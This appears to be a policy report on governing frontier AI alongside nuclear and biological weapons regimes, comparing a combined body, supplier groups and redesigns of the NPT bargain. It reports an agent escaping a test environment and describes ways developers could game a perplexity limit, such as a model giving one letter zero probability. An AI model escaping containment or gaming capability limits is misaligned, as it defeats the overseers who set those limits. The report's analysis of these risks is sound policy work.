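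Supporters of a single body give two main reasons for it. The first is that the risks interact. European Leadership Network's policy handbook *How to save the world* (2025) calls for a comprehensive international approach to nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies. The second is that states cause the same underlying problem with every risk by putting themselves first and acting too late. Metzl argues in *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance* that even a miracle on one issue would not be enough without better cooperation in general. The Regulatory Review's *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks* makes a similar case and stresses biology, where one government's failure to act can leave all the others much worse off.

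Hardly anyone has argued at length against a combined body, probably because nobody has designed one in detail. But most specialists divide up even the work on AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) explores four separate bodies: an expert commission, a standards organization, a collaborative to develop and distribute AI, and a joint safety research project. Afina and Lewis would object to putting AI in the same category as nuclear weapons. They wrote in 2023 that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could make the planet uninhabitable, but that nobody had hard evidence that AI was comparably dangerous. Even the European Leadership Network, which regrets that no body covers all the existential threats, advises governments to compartmentalize, which usually means not letting a quarrel over one issue spoil cooperation on another.

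### Biology has its own haves and have-nots

The Biological Weapons Convention has no privileged class like the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, so its members quarrel about access to technology instead. Article X requires them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, the same phrase as in Article IV of the NPT, and to avoid hampering one another's economic development. But Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons. A fermenter that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, so an exporter can cite Article III when it refuses to sell one, even if the buyer claims a right to it under Article X.

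The exporters have a supplier group here too, the Australia Group. Governments formed it in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made from ingredients bought abroad, and they later added pathogens and laboratory equipment to its lists. The group includes 42 countries and the European Union, but not China, Russia, Brazil or any African country. Non-aligned governments, with Iran among the harshest critics, have complained for decades that the group's private lists violate Article X, and that all the convention's parties should negotiate any controls together.

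The Australia Group's members reply that they are only carrying out Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention and that they refuse few sales. This defense is much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's and has the same gap. India, once a prominent critic of such groups, joined the Australia Group in 2018.

From 1995, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and an organization to run them. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Some non-aligned governments wanted the protocol to end the Australia Group's export controls, which the group's members refused. That July the United States rejected the whole draft, arguing that it would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories without catching a determined cheat. In December, on the last day of a review conference,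 the American delegation tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the parties suspended the conference for a year.

Complaints about export controls had made the verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention harder to finish, but it was a technologically advanced country, the United States, that killed it. The Americans had some reason to doubt that inspections would catch cheating, because a secret weapons program can look like an ordinary laboratory. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the Soviet Union ran such a program under the convention until defectors exposed it. But they also think that the lack of verification has undermined the convention. An AI developer facing inspectors would fear for its trade secrets, as the drug companies did, and with more reason, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole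 product.

The parties returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group missed its goal of finishing by the end of 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the group's ninth session, in August. Delegates made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but still disagreed over transfer controls. Some governments stressed access to materials and know-how, while others stressed their right to refuse exports. Peaceful cooperation under Article X and verification are also on the agenda. The last session, with five days for negotiation, begins on 7 December, and the review conference is in 2027.

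Developing countries have something to trade in biology that they lack in AI. Vaccine makers need samples of new viruses, which often appear in poor countries. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples because an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford. Governments are now negotiating an annex to the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, under which countries would share samples quickly in return for fair access to vaccines and treatments. They have promised to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

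### A veto in one field blocks the others

If a combined body worked by consensus, as NPT review conferences do, a government could hold up AI work over an unrelated dispute. The deadlock over Iran in May 2026, for example, might have delayed rules on reporting AI incidents, even if neither Iran nor the United States objected to them.

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva already handles several subjects in one body, including nuclear disarmament, material for bombs and weapons in space. Its 65 members decide by consensus, and it has not completed a treaty since 1996. For years China would not negotiate on bomb material unless talks on space weapons began as well, which the United States refused. When members agreed on a program in 2009, Pakistan blocked its implementation because a ban on producing more bomb material would have locked in India's larger stock.

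The negotiations over biological and chemical weapons are better evidence, because governments tried handling the two both together and separately. In the late 1960s Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union insisted on covering chemical weapons in the same treaty, and talks stalled. It gave way in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature about a year later. The Chemical Weapons Convention took another two decades. Had governments kept the two together, they might have had no ban on either until the 1990s. But a joint treaty might also have provided for biological inspectors, since the chemical treaty created an inspectorate and the biological one did not.

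Requiring consensus can also stop a body from keeping up with technology. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia, a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a supplier group for arms and dual-use goods, has been accused of single-handedly blocking updates to the group's control lists. Several other members have since imposed matching controls on advanced chips and other goods on their own.

### The members do not match

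India and Pakistan belong to the Biological Weapons Convention but not to the NPT. Israel belongs to neither. North Korea belongs to the convention and says it has left the NPT. Egypt is a party to the NPT but has never ratified the convention, and it has long tied its refusal to join other weapons treaties to Israel's nuclear arsenal. Linking the issues this way has left the region with fewer treaties in force and has not brought Israel into the NPT.

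The founders of a combined body would have to decide whether members must first join the NPT. If so, they would exclude India, which has more AI engineers than most of the countries they would admit. If not, many non-nuclear-weapon states would see another reward for staying out of the treaty, after the exemption nuclear suppliers gave India in 2008. The IAEA avoids this choice, but it does not have to decide who may have weapons.

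Taiwan, the main source of advanced AI chips, would be even harder to include, because Beijing would block its membership in any UN body. The IAEA no longer recognizes Taiwan's government but still inspects its reactors under an arrangement that involves the United States. Taiwan might accept a similar arrangement for chips, though it would then be enforcing rules it had no vote on.

### Nuclear status becomes a claim to AI status

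A combined body would need a board, and the countries with the highest nuclear status would expect seats on it. Wasil and colleagues find that security agreements often give more power to states with advanced capabilities while trying to represent every region, and they expect AI bodies to face the same choice. But different states lead in each field. Russia has nearly half of the world's nuclear warheads but no AI developer near the frontier. The Netherlands and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, but nobody can make the best AI chips without Dutch machines and South Korean memory.

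Russia would be unlikely to accept a lower rank in a body that also handled nuclear weapons. The founders would probably give it a permanent seat because of its warheads, and that seat would also let it vote on AI. The IAEA's history suggests that Russia would keep the seat even after the reason for it had gone. India would be offended again, because a nuclear test before 1967 would now help determine who governs a technology invented decades later.

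This is more likely because the two AI leaders are also among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. To diplomats from those five, the old list would look like a sensible starting point. Even if the founders left it out of the new body's rules, the same five states could use their vetoes whenever the body referred a violation to the Security Council.

### States can leave for other forums

Unhappy members have mostly stayed in the NPT because no rival treaty protects them from their neighbors' bombs. In AI, a government that disliked a new body's terms could turn to the World AI Cooperation Organization or Pax Silica, or join both, as Kazakhstan has. It could also take part in the UN's Global Dialogue, which is open to everyone.

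Leaving a combined body would also do more damage than leaving a specialized one. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and its government rejects international control of AI but not international nuclear inspections. If one organization handled both, a president who withdrew over AI might also end US funding for the inspections.

Supporters of a combined body could reply that governments would be more reluctant to leave it because they would lose more by leaving. That would be true of countries that value the inspections, and perhaps even of the United States. But combining the bodies would put at risk an inspection system that works reasonably well, and the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 even though leaving harmed both sides.

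### An illustration: three talks or one package

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose governments are negotiating separate agreements on nuclear weapons, biology and AI, and each negotiation has an independent 0.3 chance of deadlock. If governments insist on a package, all three negotiations must succeed. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so the package has about a 0.66 chance of failing.

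| Result | Three separate talks | One package |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreements | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Two agreements | 0.44 | 0 |
| One agreement | 0.19 | 0 |
| No agreement | 0.03 | 0.66 |

The chance of getting all three agreements is the same whether they are negotiated separately or as a package. But the package produces no agreements when only one or two of the talks would have succeeded, so it produces about one agreement on average, compared with 2.1 for separate talks.

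Trades across fields could make up for this by making each negotiation easier. The package would have to succeed 70 percent of the time to produce 2.1 agreements on average, so trades would have to cut each negotiation's chance of deadlock from 30 percent to about 11 percent. That is a reduction of almost two-thirds in every field, including any field where the blocking government wants nothing from the other two. A smaller reduction would be enough if the agreements were worth much more together than apart.

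Assuming that the three talks are independent may overstate the package's chance of failure. The same governments would be in all three, and a war could stall them all at once. If the three always deadlocked together, the package would fail only 30 percent of the time, and combining them would add no risk. But linking the talks can also create new deadlocks, because a government that could win chips by blocking a biological agreement would have a reason to block it. If each talk's chance of deadlock rose to 40 percent and the talks were independent, the package would fail 78 percent of the time.

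### The case for linking them

In a negotiation about AI alone, most countries have nothing that the United States wants. Indonesia, for example, was never going to build frontier models, so it cannot offer to give them up. In a combined negotiation, it might offer to share virus samples faster in exchange for computing capacity. The nuclear-weapon states could gain as well. They have failed for decades to meet their disarmament obligations under Article VI, and offering cheap access to AI would be a much smaller concession than giving up their warheads. Some non-aligned governments might well accept that access instead.

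World trade talks show that linking many subjects in one deal can work, but can also block agreement. In the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, governments had to accept nearly all the agreements or none. Developing countries accepted patent rules they had resisted for years, and rich countries agreed to phase out their textile quotas. Negotiators working on patents alone would have had nothing to offer India. Governments started the next round, in Doha in 2001, on the same principle but never finished it. They made progress only when they took out single subjects, such as customs procedures in 2013 and fishing subsidies in 2022.

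There are also practical arguments for a single body. An AI model may help someone design a pathogen, so inspectors who understood both AI and biology would be useful. A single body would be easier on small countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that many delegations to the Biological Weapons Convention have too few people to participate fully, and every new AI forum stretches them further. The convention has only a handful of permanent staff, so biology would probably gain the most from a shared organization.

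The best evidence for a combined body is that the IAEA has kept working while the NPT's members quarreled. Inspections have continued in nearly every country that has them. Wasil and colleagues point out that they continued in Iran even after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran suspended cooperation only in mid-2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. One reason the IAEA has kept working is that its Board can decide by vote. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, which a body working by consensus could not have done.

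This is a good answer to the fear of a veto if governments accept majority votes on AI. They accept such votes at the IAEA partly because its Board can report a violation but not punish it, and because most of the technology the agency inspects is decades old. Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to let a majority decide whether a company may train its next model.

The IAEA has also stayed out of the NPT's quarrels because it is a separate organization, with its own Statute, budget and members. If the review conferences had needed to approve its budget, their failures in 2015, 2022 and 2026 might have closed it. Its record is therefore good evidence that an inspectorate can survive a bitter political dispute, but weaker evidence that it could survive one inside its own institution.

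### What governments signed up to in November 2026

Meanwhile, governments are making agreements on AI alone. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first governments to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

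The signatories promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the results and share warnings of serious incidents. The developers also commit to having ways to shut their models down. National authorities would be responsible for oversight. Nuclear and biological weapons appear only as kinds of misuse to test for, alongside cyberattacks. That is probably the easiest way to handle the overlap between the fields, since a developer can check whether a model helps with pathogens without anyone reopening Article X. The signatories say that no state, company or international organization can manage all these risks alone.

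The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks force, and that it contains no shared limits on risk. It also leaves out chips and access, which probably made it easier to sign. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. That would give the declaration some force, but it would also create the kind of entry condition that developing countries object to when they have not helped write it.

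The other initiative came from Guterres, at the summit in Barbados on 23 November. He asked UN members "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these things, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). The summit's formal call asked states only to "begin discussions". The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of nuclear, aviation and medical technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He warned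 about AI in nuclear command systems and in the life sciences, but did not propose merging the institutions that deal with them.

Access was an immediate concern in Barbados, where participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mottley wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). She also said that, as a condition of the sale, a buyer of AI should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. By contrast, Belfield's plan would let suppliers switch off the buyer's chips.

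Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his deadline will fall to a successor the UN had not chosen when he spoke. The timing also makes a single deal on all three risks harder to negotiate. Governments are due to finish the pandemic annex, hold the biological review conference and agree on Guterres's AI framework in 2027, but the next NPT review conference is in 2031.

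## Could the bargain be rewritten so that more states would accept it?

Negotiating AI separately from nuclear and biological weapons would keep older disputes out of the talks, but an agreement would still need terms that countries without frontier developers would accept. Governments have tried terms quite different from the NPT's for chemical weapons, reactor fuel and the seabed, and companies and researchers have recently proposed others for AI. Five redesigns stand out because each addresses a different complaint about the nuclear bargain.

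### One rule for all

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, binds every party to the same ban. Under Article I, reprinted in Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, each party promises never to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it owns. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the convention. OPCW's *Article IV* required destruction to begin within two years and finish within ten, with inspectors on site. States that had chemical weapons paid for both the destruction and the inspectors, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, an Indian government guide.

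Eight countries declared stocks under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the United States, Russia and India. India had refused to join the NPT because it treated countries unequally, and in 1992 it had declared jointly with Pakistan that it had no chemical weapons. After joining the convention, India admitted to having about 1,000 tonnes, which it destroyed by 2009. The convention's equal treatment of its members probably made giving up these weapons easier for Indian leaders to defend, though they also gave up much less than a nuclear arsenal.

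The United States destroyed the last declared chemical munition in July 2023, and OPCW (2023) reports that its inspectors saw 72,304 tonnes destroyed in total. States with stockpiles could extend the ten-year deadline once, to 2012. Russia missed the extended deadline by five years and the United States by eleven, and both stayed in good standing. According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of a whole declared category of weapons of mass destruction.

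Some countries probably keep secret chemical weapons beyond the stocks they declared, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. Syria handed over its declared stock in 2014 but used sarin again in 2017. Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared weapons, someone used a Russian nerve agent in an English town, and Britain blamed Moscow.

States with chemical weapons agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention largely because they no longer needed them. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the old American stock in the mid-1980s, years before the treaty existed, and the United States still had its nuclear weapons. By contrast, no government considers frontier AI obsolete.

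The equal ban did not settle the argument over access to technology either. In March 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) and China jointly told the OPCW's Executive Council that members should remove "discriminatory restrictions" on trade in chemicals, equipment and know-how for peaceful uses. They also complained that the OPCW had moved considerable sums out of its program for cooperation with poorer members since 2018. Non-aligned governments make much the same objections under the NPT.

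An AI version would cap the size or ability of models everywhere and require companies to delete any model above the cap. Deletion is needed because a limit on training alone would let the leaders keep the models they already have. Unlike incineration, however, deletion cannot be verified, because a company could keep a copy of the model on a few disks. A ban on running such models at scale would be more practical, because that takes data centers, which inspectors could monitor. India and Pakistan would have little reason left to call the bargain unfair. American companies would bear most of the burden.

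### Guaranteed access in place of capability

Countries could also leave the dangerous part of a technology to others if they were sure of getting its products. For nuclear energy, the product is reactor fuel. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that didn't already have a full-scale working plant, and that exporters guarantee fuel to countries that gave up making it. Developing countries saw this as a new cut-off date, much like the one in the NPT. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa did not want to give up a right they might use.

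Proposals for fuel reserves met this suspicion even when they required no country to give anything up. In November 2009 the IAEA's Board approved a Russian reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium by 23 votes to 8, and all eight opponents were developing countries. A year later it approved a reserve that the IAEA itself would own, by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions. The resolution stated that the reserve would not diminish any member's right to produce its own fuel, which may have helped, and the source of the money may have helped too. The investor Warren Buffett had pledged $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2006, provided that governments added $100 million, which the United States, the EU, Norway, Kuwait and the Emirates did.

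The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large reactor. A country can buy from it at the market price if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it can get fuel nowhere else. The country must also have safeguards on all its nuclear activities and no unresolved finding against it. No country bought fuel from the bank in its first five years.

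The fuel bank's lack of use could mean that the guarantee works so well that nobody needs it, or that the commercial market was reliable anyway. It is hard to find a country that gave up enrichment because of the bank. The Emirates had renounced enrichment in 2009, a year before the Board voted to create the bank, and Brazil and Iran went on enriching. Governments accepted guaranteed access to fuel once they no longer had to give up enrichment in return, but suppliers had wanted it to replace national enrichment.

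Suppliers also worry that peaceful nuclear help gives countries the means to build the weapons they have promised not to build. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons program and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the odds. He concluded that all nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

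*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that countries receiving the IAEA's own help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to work on weapons. Most of the agency's projects concern other things, such as treating cancer and breeding crops.

Fuhrmann's critics replied in the same journal in 2010. Among other objections, they doubted that civilian help was the cause, arguing that security and politics drive the decision to build a bomb and that most recipients never sought one. Causation could also run the other way, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help. One of the critics, Matthew Kroenig, had linked proliferation to a much narrower kind of aid in *Importing the Bomb* (2009): enrichment and reprocessing plants, weapons-grade material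 and bomb designs.

Nicholas Miller goes further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), arguing that a nuclear power program makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build, because it attracts foreign attention and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. History partly supports him. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China all had the bomb before they had a nuclear power station, and Israel and North Korea have the bomb but have never had a nuclear power station.

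These results conflict less than they seem to. Help with enrichment and reprocessing probably spreads the ability to make weapons, while the evidence that most other help does so is weak. But Miller argues that nuclear power is safe partly because buyers come to depend on their suppliers, and Malaysia and India object to dependence in AI.

A recent example comes from AI. One of the models in the US government's June 2026 ban was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who work with a research group at Uppsala University, write in *Access is Not Safety* that Anthropic had opened the model to European organizations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, only ten days before the ban. They say the stated reason for the ban proved overstated.

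An AI counterpart to the fuel bank would therefore have to be outside the supplier's control. An agency might keep a copy of a leading model in a third country, with enough chips to run it, for members that lose access through no fault of their own. Unlike uranium, which can be stored for decades, a model falls behind in months, so its developers would have to keep replacing the copy. They would also have to trust the agency to keep it secure.

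Gomes would let model weights circulate widely and build the safeguards into chips, which would record or limit what people do with them, under an agency somewhat like the IAEA. He argues that denying access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people toward smugglers and unmonitored services, and cites a network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. His main worry about open models is how easily people can remove their safeguards. In one experiment he cites, ten training examples and less than 20 cents were enough to remove the safeguards from a closed model that the company let customers adjust. But most chips in use today lack the built-in controls his proposal requires, and Gomes admits that replacing them would take time.

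Bangladesh and Belize would gain most from guaranteed access. Suppliers would lose the power to cut customers off and would risk losing their lead, since a competitor needs only access to a model to distill it.

### Deadlines for the leaders

Article VI of the NPT sets no deadline for disarmament, and the have-nots have complained about the results ever since. Deadlines can work between great powers. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 intermediate-range missiles by June 1991, on schedule and in front of each other's inspectors. But each side disarmed in return for the other doing the same, not for the sake of countries that had no such missiles. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

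Leading AI companies have now suggested limits on themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin's summary, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

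The proposal doesn't give dates, set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. In these respects it resembles Article VI. It is more concrete about measurement, because Altman and Brockman suggest a yardstick that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before.

The limit would be set on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum.

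Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of common limits and publishes Anthropic's figures, but raises three objections to this measure.

Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, and much of the recent progress came from there. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison Kaplan makes with OpenAI's models, using a broad index of ability:

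| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A floor at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that companies under such a limit could make the score look worse without making the model weaker, or move their effort into reinforcement learning. He considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Anthropic uses thousands of training environments at that stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

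Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrate the first kind of evasion in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They imagine a model that never produces the letter Z because it gives every Z a probability of zero. Since −ln *p* grows without bound as *p* approaches zero, the model's perplexity is infinite, so it would pass any limit and could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch a trick this crude, though perhaps not a subtler one. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a flawed standard can be improved.

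Their other worry, which matters more for the have-nots, is that developers who stop at the limit could keep finding better methods and use them once the pause ends. Companies in India or the Emirates might catch up with the released models during the pause, only to fall behind again afterward. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on better training methods.

Counting compute does not avoid the problem. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Belfield's certification scheme would have started at that threshold, so it would have missed them.

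Kaplan would combine measures of a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check these measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The only element with a set time period comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has proposed that a company wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research.

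Some evidence suggests that developers will accept delays. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and in late November Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks. But each company acted alone and could end its pause whenever it liked.

A limit that applies to the leading companies first would largely meet Pakistan's objection that a slower pace must not become gatekeeping. But it could still turn into an entry test, because companies that reached the first limit years later, probably with fewer safety researchers, would have to prove their safeguards by standards that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely written. The proposal also gives no role to governments of countries without frontier developers, beyond Altman and Brockman's remark that society must decide how far AI should go.

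### Sharing control

Many of the have-nots' complaints are about who decides, and changing how votes are allocated can meet those. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 seats, and members elect countries to them by regional group. Some seats go to countries with large chemical industries, but no country has a permanent seat or a veto. Russia, which declared the largest stock of chemical weapons, lost its seat in 2023 and has failed to regain it every year since. In November 2026 it got 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to УНН's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Its ambassador complained that one political bloc now holds more than a third of the Council, Russian state television reported (Теляшев, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*, 2026).

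The members can also vote to punish a state. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 to 15 for using chemical weapons. They restored those rights in July 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). So a body can work for decades without reserving power for the great powers, and a great power can lose a vote and remain a member. But Russia has less at stake there than it would in AI, since it says it has no chemical weapons left.

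The United States has been less willing to accept shared control of a technology that it leads. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea placed deep-sea mining under an international authority and required mining companies to share their technology with it and with developing countries. American companies wanted these terms changed, and President Reagan refused to sign. In 1994 the other governments dropped the duty to share technology and promised the largest economy, the United States, a seat on the authority's council. The United States has still never joined, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits without going through the authority.

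The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a milder voting rule. Since 1990, its most important decisions have needed a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. Every UN member has joined the treaty. An AI body could similarly require both the countries with frontier developers and those without to agree before it changed a threshold. Each group could then block a rule but not impose one on the other.

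Regional treaties share control in another way, by leaving the great powers out of the membership. In 1967, the Treaty of Tlatelolco created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in an inhabited region (Anduiza 2026, *Latin America's Long Game*). More than 20 countries signed at first, and all of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually ratified it. The members all accept the same ban and jointly run the agency that oversees it.

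The best evidence for Tlatelolco's approach is Brazil and Argentina, which both abstained on the NPT in 1968 and ran secretive nuclear programs for years afterward. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. Both brought Tlatelolco fully into force for themselves in 1994 and joined the NPT within the next four years. Civilian governments had replaced the generals by then, which probably mattered more than any treaty. But the equal arrangements came before the NPT and may have made its unequal terms easier to accept. Brazil also kept its enrichment technology.

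The treaty has a separate protocol for non-members, in which the nuclear-weapon states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. All five ratified it. China did so in 1974, eighteen years before it joined the NPT.

Latin American governments could copy the protocol for AI, though they would have less to offer than in 1967, because few of them could build frontier models. They could agree on common conditions for foreign data centers, pool their chips and ask the United States and China to promise not to cut off access to models already in use. Both countries would give up little in ordinary times by making that promise, but it would not slow frontier development or make it safer. Anduiza reports that the region is already pressing for a narrower rule that would keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

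### Joint projects among middle powers

Countries that cannot build frontier AI alone might build it together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a University of Oxford memo, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose this for what they call AI bridge powers, countries with substantial talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier by themselves. The memo argues that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese models or avoid them and fall behind.

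The members would pool chips, researchers and data, run a few central facilities and share the costs. The memo cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Its most hopeful figure is that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. That includes researchers who moved to America long ago and may not want to leave, so the figure reflects ties to these countries more than the number of researchers available to work on the project.

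The memo's figures on compute are less encouraging. In October 2025, known clusters in the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips, while those in the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. The memo projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to nearly $21 billion.

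The Anthropic disclosure suggests that a single training run may be easier to afford than that. In training, an H100 might manage 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size of each of the five "gigafactories" that the EU plans, would reach 10^26 calculations in about 29 days. But a developer also needs compute for the experiments before a successful run, for reinforcement learning and for serving users. Anthropic's low figure reflects methods that the company doesn't publish.

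Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make the case for Sweden, which could offer low-carbon electricity and researchers. They point to distributed training, which lets data centers in several countries work on one model. They admit that nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models, and that Europe has only about a tenth of America's operating AI compute. Distributed training would also help others hide a large project by splitting it among several sites, a weakness Belfield admits in his own plan.

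Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think the main gain from a partnership is influence over how developers train and test a model, which access alone doesn't bring. They concede that a partnership would not automatically be more careful than a company. It would have its own reasons to hurry, since Abecassis and colleagues want it to reach the frontier and then keep up with or even pass it.

By design, this would mostly add members to the upper tier rather than end the divide. A country needs substantial AI resources to count as a bridge power, so India and the Emirates might qualify but Kenya would not. The memo suggests scaling access and licensing rights to each member's contribution, though it would also admit research partners with a lesser role. It argues that a group of states with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a technology from outsiders. That may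 be true, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members and has kept its restrictions for half a century.

Nuclear history has close precedents. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together in a venture called Urenco. It gave two countries without nuclear weapons a share in one of the most sensitive nuclear technologies, and they still have it. Countries outside the venture got no share, though A. Q. Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took its centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Iran's experience with Eurodif, a similar French-led project, shows that a minority stake does not guarantee supply. Iran bought into Eurodif in the 1970s and lent it $1 billion, but never received any enriched uranium after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials still cite this as a reason to make their own.

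### What Washington and Beijing would refuse

| Redesign | Washington's reason to refuse | Beijing's reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | It would give up its lead and admit foreign inspectors | A cap at today's level could leave China short of chips for good, and inspectors would enter its companies |
| Guaranteed access | It could no longer cut off users, and Chinese companies could distill the models | None, unless recipients had to give up building their own |
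| Deadlines for the leaders | Its companies would have to wait while China caught up | Outside auditors, and limits that American companies wrote |
| Shared control | International officials could overrule American companies | Other countries could vote on Chinese companies |
| Joint middle-power projects | They would compete with American AI using American chips | An exclusive bloc of American allies might shut China out |

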